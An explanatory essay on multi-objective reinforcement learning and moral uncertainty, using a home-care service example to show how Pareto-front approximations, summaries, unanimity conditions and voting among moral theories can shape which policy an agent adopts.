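A committee that wanted a compromise would find none among the policies that are optimal under some linear weighting. Designers may not realize they have accepted this restriction. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that some researchers use "Pareto coverage set" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although their methods can find only the latter.

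Lorenz dominance sorts each policy's scores from lowest to highest, replaces them with running totals, and compares those totals by Pareto dominance. In the example, every outcome's scores add up to 2,097,150, so the comparison depends only on the lower score. That score is highest, at 1,048,574, when the largest decision goes to one objective and the other 19 go to the other. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) applies this rule to learning agents, in tests with two to ten objectives.

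The rule reflects two principles that Siddique and colleagues include in their definition of fairness. Impartiality means that swapping two scores makes no difference. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving points from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Both are plausible when each score is one person's benefit, but much less so when the scores are welfare and fairness, since they make A and C equally good just because each has a 10 and a 2. The rule also leaves all three policies on the care service's front, because the running totals are 2 and 12 for A and C, and 5 and 10 for B.

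Siddique and colleagues also argue that a convex coverage set always contains the fairest policies, as measured by the generalized Gini function. This is true if the agent may randomize, but not if it must choose one of the care service's four policies. With weights of 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher, B scores 5, while A and C each score 4.4. B is the fairest of the four by this measure, but the convex coverage set leaves it out.

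### Merging policies within a tolerance

*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) defines an approximate front by a tolerance τ. For every policy on the true front, the approximate front must contain one whose score on each objective is within τ of that policy's score. In the example with 20 decisions, neighbouring outcomes differ by 2 points on each objective. With a tolerance of 105,000 points, one outcome can represent itself and 52,500 neighbours on each side, so ten outcomes can represent the whole front.

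For the care service, A and B differ by 5 points on welfare and 3 on fairness, while B and C differ by 3 and 5. With a tolerance of 5 points, B alone can represent the whole front, even though linear weights discard it. With any smaller tolerance, all three policies have to stay.

Few people would consider 5 points negligible here, but a small tolerance also needs a justification. If a tenth of a point of welfare corresponds to one broken hip that a visit would have prevented, a designer who sets the tolerance at 0.1 is treating that injury as too small to matter. The designer also has to decide whether to use the same tolerance for every objective, which depends on the units.

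Röpke's algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, builds an approximate front without computing the full one. With a tolerance of 1, it would work roughly as follows for the care service:

1. It maximizes each objective separately, which finds A and C. The scores on each objective range from 2 to 10, so any other policy must lie in the square between (2, 2) and (10, 10).
2. It looks for an undominated policy that beats (2, 2) by at least 1 point on both objectives, and finds B.
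3. It looks for one that beats (5, 2) by at least 1 point on both. There is none, so it rules out the region between A and B.
4. It does the same for (2, 5), rules out the region between B and C, and stops.

Each search has a single objective, so designers can use ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike linear weights, the searches can find unsupported policies such as B.

Röpke also proves a limit on the number of searches. If the range of each objective is k times the tolerance, the algorithm needs at most k^d − (k−1)^d searches. With k = 10, the limits are:

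| Objectives | Maximum number of searches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 271 |
| 4 | 3,439 |
| 10 | 6,513,215,599 |

These are worst cases, but each search may involve training an agent. Doubling the tolerance lowers the limit for ten objectives to about 8.7 million, which is still far too many. A designer with many moral objectives may therefore choose a coarse tolerance, which treats larger differences as negligible, to save computing time rather than for any ethical reason.

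### What current methods compute

Röpke tested the algorithm on problems with two, three and four objectives. In Deep Sea Treasure, which has two objectives, it recovered the complete front in every run with two of the three learning methods he tried. In the four-objective problem, a robot arm tries to stay close to four balls at once. Nobody knows the full front for this problem, so Röpke compared each method with the best policies that any of them had found. On scores that could range from −50 to 40, the most accurate version of his algorithm came within about 3 points of all those policies on average, and the least accurate came within about 15.

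*C-MORL* (2024) handles up to nine objectives. It trains a few policies with fixed weights, then extends the front from those with the fewest neighbours. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the true set of Pareto-optimal policies as typically intractable and approximates it with a finite set.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) describes a single network that learns from past episodes which actions led to which total scores. The user then specifies the totals to aim for, so a committee that wanted B could ask for (5, 5). The user has to know which totals are attainable, but need not express a preference as weights.

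Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, instead use a network that takes linear weights as input and produces a policy. They trained it to control a simulated humanoid robot with six objectives, including energy efficiency, smooth movement and arm swinging. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes, and they plotted a front of 30,720 policies. They report that AMOR, a 2025 method, needed five days for seven objectives on a different task. They acknowledge that linear weights can find only convex fronts, a limit their method shares with most others for this kind of robot control.

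Even 30,720 policies sample a six-objective front sparsely. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that trying 100 values for each of n objectives takes 100^n samples, which is a trillion for six. A grid of 30,720 points would have fewer than six values per objective. The network has to generalize between the trade-offs it saw in training. It will produce a policy for any weights a user enters, but the user may not know how well that policy matches those weights.

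Yang and colleagues also let users describe a trade-off in words, such as "run aggressively" or "run economically". They generated the training descriptions from numerical weights with fixed templates. If the care service did this, whoever wrote the templates would decide how much welfare the agent gives up when a user tells it to "be fair to outlying patients", and the user would never see the weight.

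A front can also shrink because of how the agent learned its objectives. Drago and colleagues infer rewards from an expert's comparisons and prove that these rewards always recover the policies that are best under equal weights. With two objectives, the other recovered policies are also Pareto-optimal, but the recovered set does not cover the whole front. With three objectives, the guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal. The front therefore loses policies that heavily favor one objective, without anyone judging them unacceptable.

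### Choosing from a front that is too large to inspect

Reymond and colleagues argue that a front makes the decision-maker's task much simpler, because people can review all the available policies and know the consequences of each choice in advance. This argument is convincing for three policies, but reviewing 30,720 policies at one minute each would take 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Janwani and colleagues illustrate their front with two three-dimensional plots and three example policies.

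Whoever selects the policies to show can decide the outcome without expressing a view about it. Suppose the care committee has time to consider only two policies, and the service shows it the pair with the largest hypervolume, which is the area the pair covers measured from a reference point with poor scores. Röpke warns that hypervolume depends strongly on the choice of reference point.

| Reference point | A and C | A and B | B and C | What the committee sees |
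|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 36 | 35 | 35 | A and C |
| (1, 1) | 17 | 21 | 21 | B, with either A or C |

Setting the reference point at (0, 0) is a technical choice by the analyst, but it excludes B before the committee votes. A committee that would have voted for B can then choose only between A and C.

People can keep more control if they search the front themselves instead of picking from a list. The committee could use the kind of query that Röpke's algorithm uses, such as whether any policy scores at least 4 on both objectives. In the example with 20 decisions, it could make them one by one. Each answer halves the number of remaining outcomes, so 20 answers select one of 1,048,576. The size of a front is therefore not a barrier in itself if people can break the choice into questions they understand. In other problems, separate answers can combine into a dominated plan, as when one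 committee chose C for visits and another chose E for deliveries. The service would still have to check the result against the whole front.

When the agent may randomize, the front usually contains infinitely many policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for long-run average costs, the front consists of flat pieces with deterministic policies at the corners. Neighbouring corners differ in what the agent does in just one state. With 20 states and two actions in each, a corner has at most 20 neighbours on the front. A committee could therefore explore the front by starting from one policy and considering changes to what the agent does in one situation at a time, such as when a nurse calls in sick.

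The paper recommends the corners and the edges between them as a representative set, partly because policies on an edge randomize in only one state. It acknowledges that someone with nonlinear preferences might want a policy from the interior of a flat piece, which can require randomizing in more states. Restricting the committee to corners and edges would therefore favor policies that are simple to carry out. Simplicity may be a good reason to prefer them, but the committee should know that it influenced the selection.

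A service can test how much its summary influences the choice by preparing a second summary with a different rule. If the committee chooses a similar policy from both, the summary has probably done little harm. For the 20 decisions, linear weights keep only the two extremes and Lorenz dominance keeps only near-equal splits, so no policy appears in both summaries. Whoever picked the rule would have made most of the decision, so the committee should either pick the rule or be able to ask for policies that the summary left out.

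## Unanimity among moral theories as a minimal constraint

A committee that distrusts every rule for shrinking a front may still accept the unanimity condition, under which any judgment shared by all the moral theories it takes seriously should stand. To apply this condition, we let each entry in a value vector be the verdict of a whole moral theory instead of the score for one consideration. If one theory judges the care service's policies only by welfare and another only by fairness, the entries are the same numbers as before.

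The condition has two forms:

- Weak unanimity: if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Strong unanimity: if every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, and at least one theory ranks it higher, the overall ranking puts it higher. If every theory ranks the two options equally, so does the overall ranking.

Both forms of unanimity rank B above D. They differ on a policy with scores (5, 4), which ties with B on welfare. Only strong unanimity ranks B above that policy.

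### Why the condition looks safe

Unanimity uses only each theory's ranking of the options. It doesn't require comparing a point on the welfare theory's scale with a point on the fairness theory's scale, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) quotes Edward Gracely's view that they are "essentially meaningless". The designer also doesn't need exact credences (degrees of belief in each theory), only to know which theories have a credence above zero.

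The strong form excludes some methods that people have defended, such as My Favourite Theory, which ranks options by whichever theory has the highest credence. If that is the welfare theory, it ranks B and (5, 4) as equally good, although the fairness theory favors B and no theory favors (5, 4).

But unanimity settles few comparisons. The care service's four policies form six pairs, and the two theories agree only about B and D. They would no longer agree about that pair if the committee added a theory that values only continuity of care, on which D scores 8 and B scores 3. A theory could have this effect even if its credence were one in a million, or if it were absurd, such as one on which long drives are good in themselves. If a designer gave some credence to every possible ranking, the theories would not be unanimous about any pair.

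The designer could ignore theories with a credence below, say, 1%. But then a tiny change in credence could create or remove a verdict, and Riedener finds such thresholds implausible. The result would also depend on how the designer counts theories. If one view were divided into ten variants with a credence of 0.5% each, the designer would ignore all ten, even though their combined credence is 5%.

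### Harsanyi's theorem

Unanimity has much stronger consequences in combination with expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 for the preferences of people in a society, and Riedener proves a version for theories about which outcomes are better. It makes three assumptions:

- Each theory's ranking, including its ranking of gambles, obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking obeys them too.
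- Strong unanimity holds.

The axioms are transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity. Continuity means that if one option is better than another, a small enough chance of getting something else instead does not reverse the order.

It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with a positive weight on each theory. The care service shows why, if each theory judges a gamble by its average score:

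1. Because the overall ranking obeys expected utility, we can give each option an overall value such that a gamble's value is the average of the values of its possible results.
2. If two options get the same score from every theory, unanimity makes them equally good. The overall value therefore depends only on the theories' scores, so we can write it as g(welfare, fairness).
3. A coin toss between A and C has average scores of (6, 6), so by step 2 its value is g(6, 6). By step 1 its value is also halfway between g(10, 2) and g(2, 10).
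4. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any odds, so g cannot curve. It must be a weighted sum, perhaps plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.
5. By strong unanimity, a higher score from one theory with no loss from the others must raise g, so every weight is positive.

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. Riedener also ranks options under different credences, which lets him separate each weight into the credence in the theory and a factor that sets the theory's scale. He defines comparisons between theories by how much each one counts in the overall ranking and does not measure the scale factor independently. A committee would therefore have to make some overall judgements before it could work out an exchange rate.

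Riedener's version also requires a ranking of options that nobody will ever face. One example is pressing a button made by a demon who knows which moral theory is true. The button helps an animal if one theory is true and a person if another is. Riedener replies that such a button is conceivable, so a theory of what to do under moral uncertainty should cover it.

For the care service, unanimity alone leaves A, B and C open, but the theorem excludes B because no weighted sum of welfare and fairness ranks B first.

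### What a designer can give up

Suppose the committee wants B because it has the highest product of welfare and fairness. There are two ways to extend this rule to gambles:

| Option | Average scores | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2, 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6, 6 | 36 | 20 |

Multiplying the averages respects unanimity, because it ranks the toss above B, as both theories do. But it violates Independence, which requires a toss between A and C to be exactly as good as either, since the rule ranks A and C as equally good. Averaging the products obeys expected utility but violates unanimity, because it ranks B above the toss. Riedener finds the same pattern for aversion to moral risk, which violates Independence if it applies to each theory's expected value and violates unanimity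 if it applies to single outcomes.

A designer who wants to keep unanimity therefore has three choices. The first is to accept weights, which means giving up B and deciding how much each theory counts.

The second is to drop completeness. At the extreme, the overall ranking contains only the verdicts on which all theories agree, and Riedener calls such a ranking "radically incomplete". He prefers a middle position that uses a set of utility functions, similar to the committee's range of permissible weights but applied to whole theories. He argues that when a theory that values beauty conflicts with one that values well-being, a little extra beauty in one option need not settle which option is better. His theorem for this case assumes that some combination of theory and outcome is best and another is worst, so it does not cover a ranking by unanimity alone. An agent with incomplete rankings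 also needs a way to choose between unranked options.

The third choice is to drop expected utility, either for the overall ranking or for the theories themselves. The committee does the former when it multiplies the averages. Riedener accepts that some theories violate the axioms, such as one on which any gain in well-being outweighs any gain in beauty. His theorem does not apply to these theories, though he considers them comparatively implausible.

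A small change lets My Favourite Theory satisfy strong unanimity, but the changed theory violates Continuity. Suppose the service ranks policies by welfare and uses fairness only to break ties. A policy with scores (10, 3) now beats A. But if that policy carried a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with C instead, its average welfare would fall just below 10, and A would rank higher.

Some philosophers would give up unanimity about gambles. Riedener discusses an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve about two people, Antonio and Leonore. Each can have 20 units of good, or a coin toss can give one of them 31 and the other 10. The toss is better for each in expectation, by 20.5 to 20, but it guarantees inequality, so an egalitarian may reject it. Riedener sees no similar reason to want two moral theories to score equally. Unlike Leonore, a theory is not worse off when it gets the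 low score. Someone who objects to the care service's toss on behalf of outlying patients can build that objection into the fairness theory by ranking the toss below B, and the two theories would then no longer agree.

### Voting among theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, started from the problem that multi-objective methods find good trade-offs but do not determine which policy to use. Summing the theories' scores, weighted by credence, would favor whichever theory used the smallest units. They proposed instead that each theory's influence depend only on its credence, which led them to voting.

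Any voting method faces Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of rankings into an overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- It satisfies weak unanimity.
- Its ranking of two options does not depend on any third option.
- No single voter always decides the result.

The care service shows how the conflict arises. Suppose the welfare, fairness and continuity theories have equal credence, and a majority vote decides each pair of options. A beats B on welfare and continuity, B beats D on welfare and fairness, and D beats A on fairness and continuity. Majority voting meets all three conditions, but here it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A weighted sum avoids the problem by using the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but the scores must be on a common scale.

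In Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program receives the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions during the task. The agent weights each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train together towards a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that this method violates unanimity. It also tends to prevent compromise, because a program may use all its votes on the action its theory rates highest, even if the theory rates that action only slightly above the others. If only the welfare and fairness theories voted, B could lose because neither theory rates it highest.

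Their second method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and adds them up, weighted by credence. In a single choice this is a linear weighting, so it respects unanimity but can never select B. However, its choice between two policies can depend on a third. If the welfare theory has a credence of 0.52 and the fairness theory has 0.48, the method selects A from the four policies. If a useless policy with scores (0, 4) is added, the welfare scores become more spread out and the fairness scores less so. This reduces the relative weight on welfare, and the method selects C.

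### Theories with very high stakes

A theory with a very low credence can still control a weighted sum if its scores are large enough, which philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. An unconscious person in the right-hand room will die without help. There is a 50% chance that the left-hand room's four residents are still inside. A utilitarian theory favors the left-hand room, where the robot can expect to save two people, while a duty-based theory favors the unconscious person, who is in plain sight.

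| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The weighted sum sends the robot to the right, although the theory with 99% of the credence favors the left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how little credence the dominating theory has. They propose two alternatives, both of which send the robot to the left. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each action, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and adds up the rest. The highest median ranks each action by its middle score, weighting theories by credence. It is never fanatical, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect.

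The highest-median rule satisfies weak unanimity but not strong unanimity. If the utilitarian theory ranked the two rooms equally, the rooms would have equal medians, even though the duty-based theory favors the right room and no theory favors the other.

The trimmed mean can violate even weak unanimity, because it may discard a theory's score for one action and keep it for another. Suppose the limit is 10% of credence at each end:

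| Theory's credence | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 199 |

Every theory ranks the first action higher, but the method discards that action's score of 1,000. This leaves it with a total of 135, or 150 if the remaining credences are rescaled to add to 1. The method discards nothing from the second action, which wins with a total of 153.9. A designer who guards against fanaticism this way may therefore lose the protection that unanimity was supposed to provide.

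### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, openly violate weak unanimity and defend the result. They argue that a robot should trust a theory less when it cannot reliably do the calculations the theory requires. Because this reliability can vary between actions, each action has its own set of credences.

Their theorem covers any method of combining theories that meets a modest condition. Whenever some theory's score for one action exceeds some theory's score for another, there must be credences under which the method ranks the first action higher. If credences can vary freely with circumstances, every such method sometimes violates weak unanimity.

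In one example, a robot considers two rooms. The left room contains insulin that many patients may need because of a military blockade, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism requires calculating the consequences of each action. A two-level theory requires following a rule, such as saving lives, when one applies, and calculating consequences otherwise. Because the robot has little computing power, it multiplies by 0.1 its credence in any theory that requires calculation. It then rescales the credences for each room so that they add to 1.

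| | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right even though both theories favor the left room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups may disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in several large departments but a lower rate overall, mainly because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the robot's violation of unanimity is not a problem.

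The Berkeley comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the robot's choice. The women at Berkeley did apply to different departments, whereas the robot's weights differ because of how the designer adjusted them. The result also depends on each theory's zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores changes neither its ranking nor the gap between the rooms, but the left room then wins by 1 to 0. If the credences were the same for every option, this shift could not affect the result, because only differences in value would count.

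The adjustment also fails to account for the doubtful calculation about the insulin. Both theories rely on that calculation, so the robot multiplies both credences for the left room by 0.1, and the rescaling cancels this out. Revising the forecast itself would be more direct. If the blockade might soon end, the insulin is worth less according to both theories, and they might no longer agree on the left room.

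### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Unanimity is also questionable when people agree only because their factual beliefs differ. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement does not deserve the same respect as agreement based on shared reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. If each is confident of winning, at least one is mistaken.

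The same can happen in the care service. Suppose it can sign a long contract with nurses who live in town. Supporters of the welfare theory think the town has a 90% chance of growing. They value the contract at +1 if it does, because the nurses will be busy, and at −5 if it does not. Supporters of the fairness theory put the chance of growth at only 10%. They value the contract at −5 if the town grows, because outlying patients will be neglected, and at +1 if it does not, because the nurses will have time to travel. Not signing has a value of 0.

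| | Chance of growth | Value if the town grows | Value if it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Fairness theory | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both groups want to sign, so unanimity favors the contract. But whether or not the town grows, the result is worth +1 under one theory and −5 under the other, an average of −2. The agreement would disappear if the groups shared a forecast, because the welfare theory favors signing only if the chance of growth is above 5/6, and the fairness theory only if it is below 1/6.

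Riedener replies that this problem does not arise for moral theories, because a theory of value does not come with its own probabilities. In his examples, Leonore dislikes apples and Antonio dislikes oranges, so they both gain by swapping fruit. Felix is certain it will rain tomorrow and Mariane is certain it will snow, so they may both want to bet £100 on the weather, but they cannot both win. The disagreement between moral theories is like Leonore and Antonio's, because it is about value and not about what will happen. Moral theories also nearly always give different reasons for their verdicts, so their unanimity would hardly ever count if different reasons were enough to discredit it.

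The reply is convincing when a designer uses one model of the world to score every option for every theory. A standard multi-objective agent does this, because it computes its whole value vector from a single set of transition probabilities. The reply is weaker if the theories stand for groups of people and the designer learns each group's ranking from its choices, because those choices reflect the group's forecasts as well as its values. The designer should ask about forecasts separately, or test whether the groups still agree when they all use the same forecasts.

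### Unanimity and rights

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even agreement based on shared facts can conflict with individual rights. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells his example of a book that Lewd, Prude or nobody will read. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, and Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself. If each may decide whether he himself reads it, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

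The care service could face the same problem with a single home monitor and two patients, Anna and Ben. Anna dislikes the monitor and would prefer nobody to have it. But she would rather have it herself than see it go to Ben, because she thinks it would make him anxious. Ben would like to have it but thinks Anna needs it more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nobody has it | Anna has it | Ben has it |
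| Ben | Anna has it | Ben has it | Nobody has it |

If each patient may decide what goes into their own home, Anna's right puts "nobody" above "Anna", and Ben's right puts "Ben" above "nobody". Unanimity puts "Anna" above "Ben", which completes a cycle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes the paradox as an inconsistency between weak unanimity, individual freedom and the requirement that a method work for every combination of preferences. One way to avoid the conflict is to restrict which preferences count, for instance by ignoring Anna's wishes about Ben's home. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can persist even if people may describe the same events differently.

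Sen's conflict concerns people's preferences, but unanimity among moral theories can threaten rights more directly. The welfare and fairness theories might both rank putting the monitor in Anna's home above leaving it unused, even if she refuses it. Unanimity would then override her refusal. The committee could prevent this by adding a theory that forbids treatment without consent, since one theory that ranks the options differently is enough to break unanimity. But the two options would then be unranked, and the agent might still pick the one Anna refused.

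In a safer design, the agent first removes any option that a patient has refused and had the right to refuse, then compares the rest. Anna's refusal would then leave the monitor with Ben, even though both would rather she had it. She could still avoid that result by choosing to accept the monitor.
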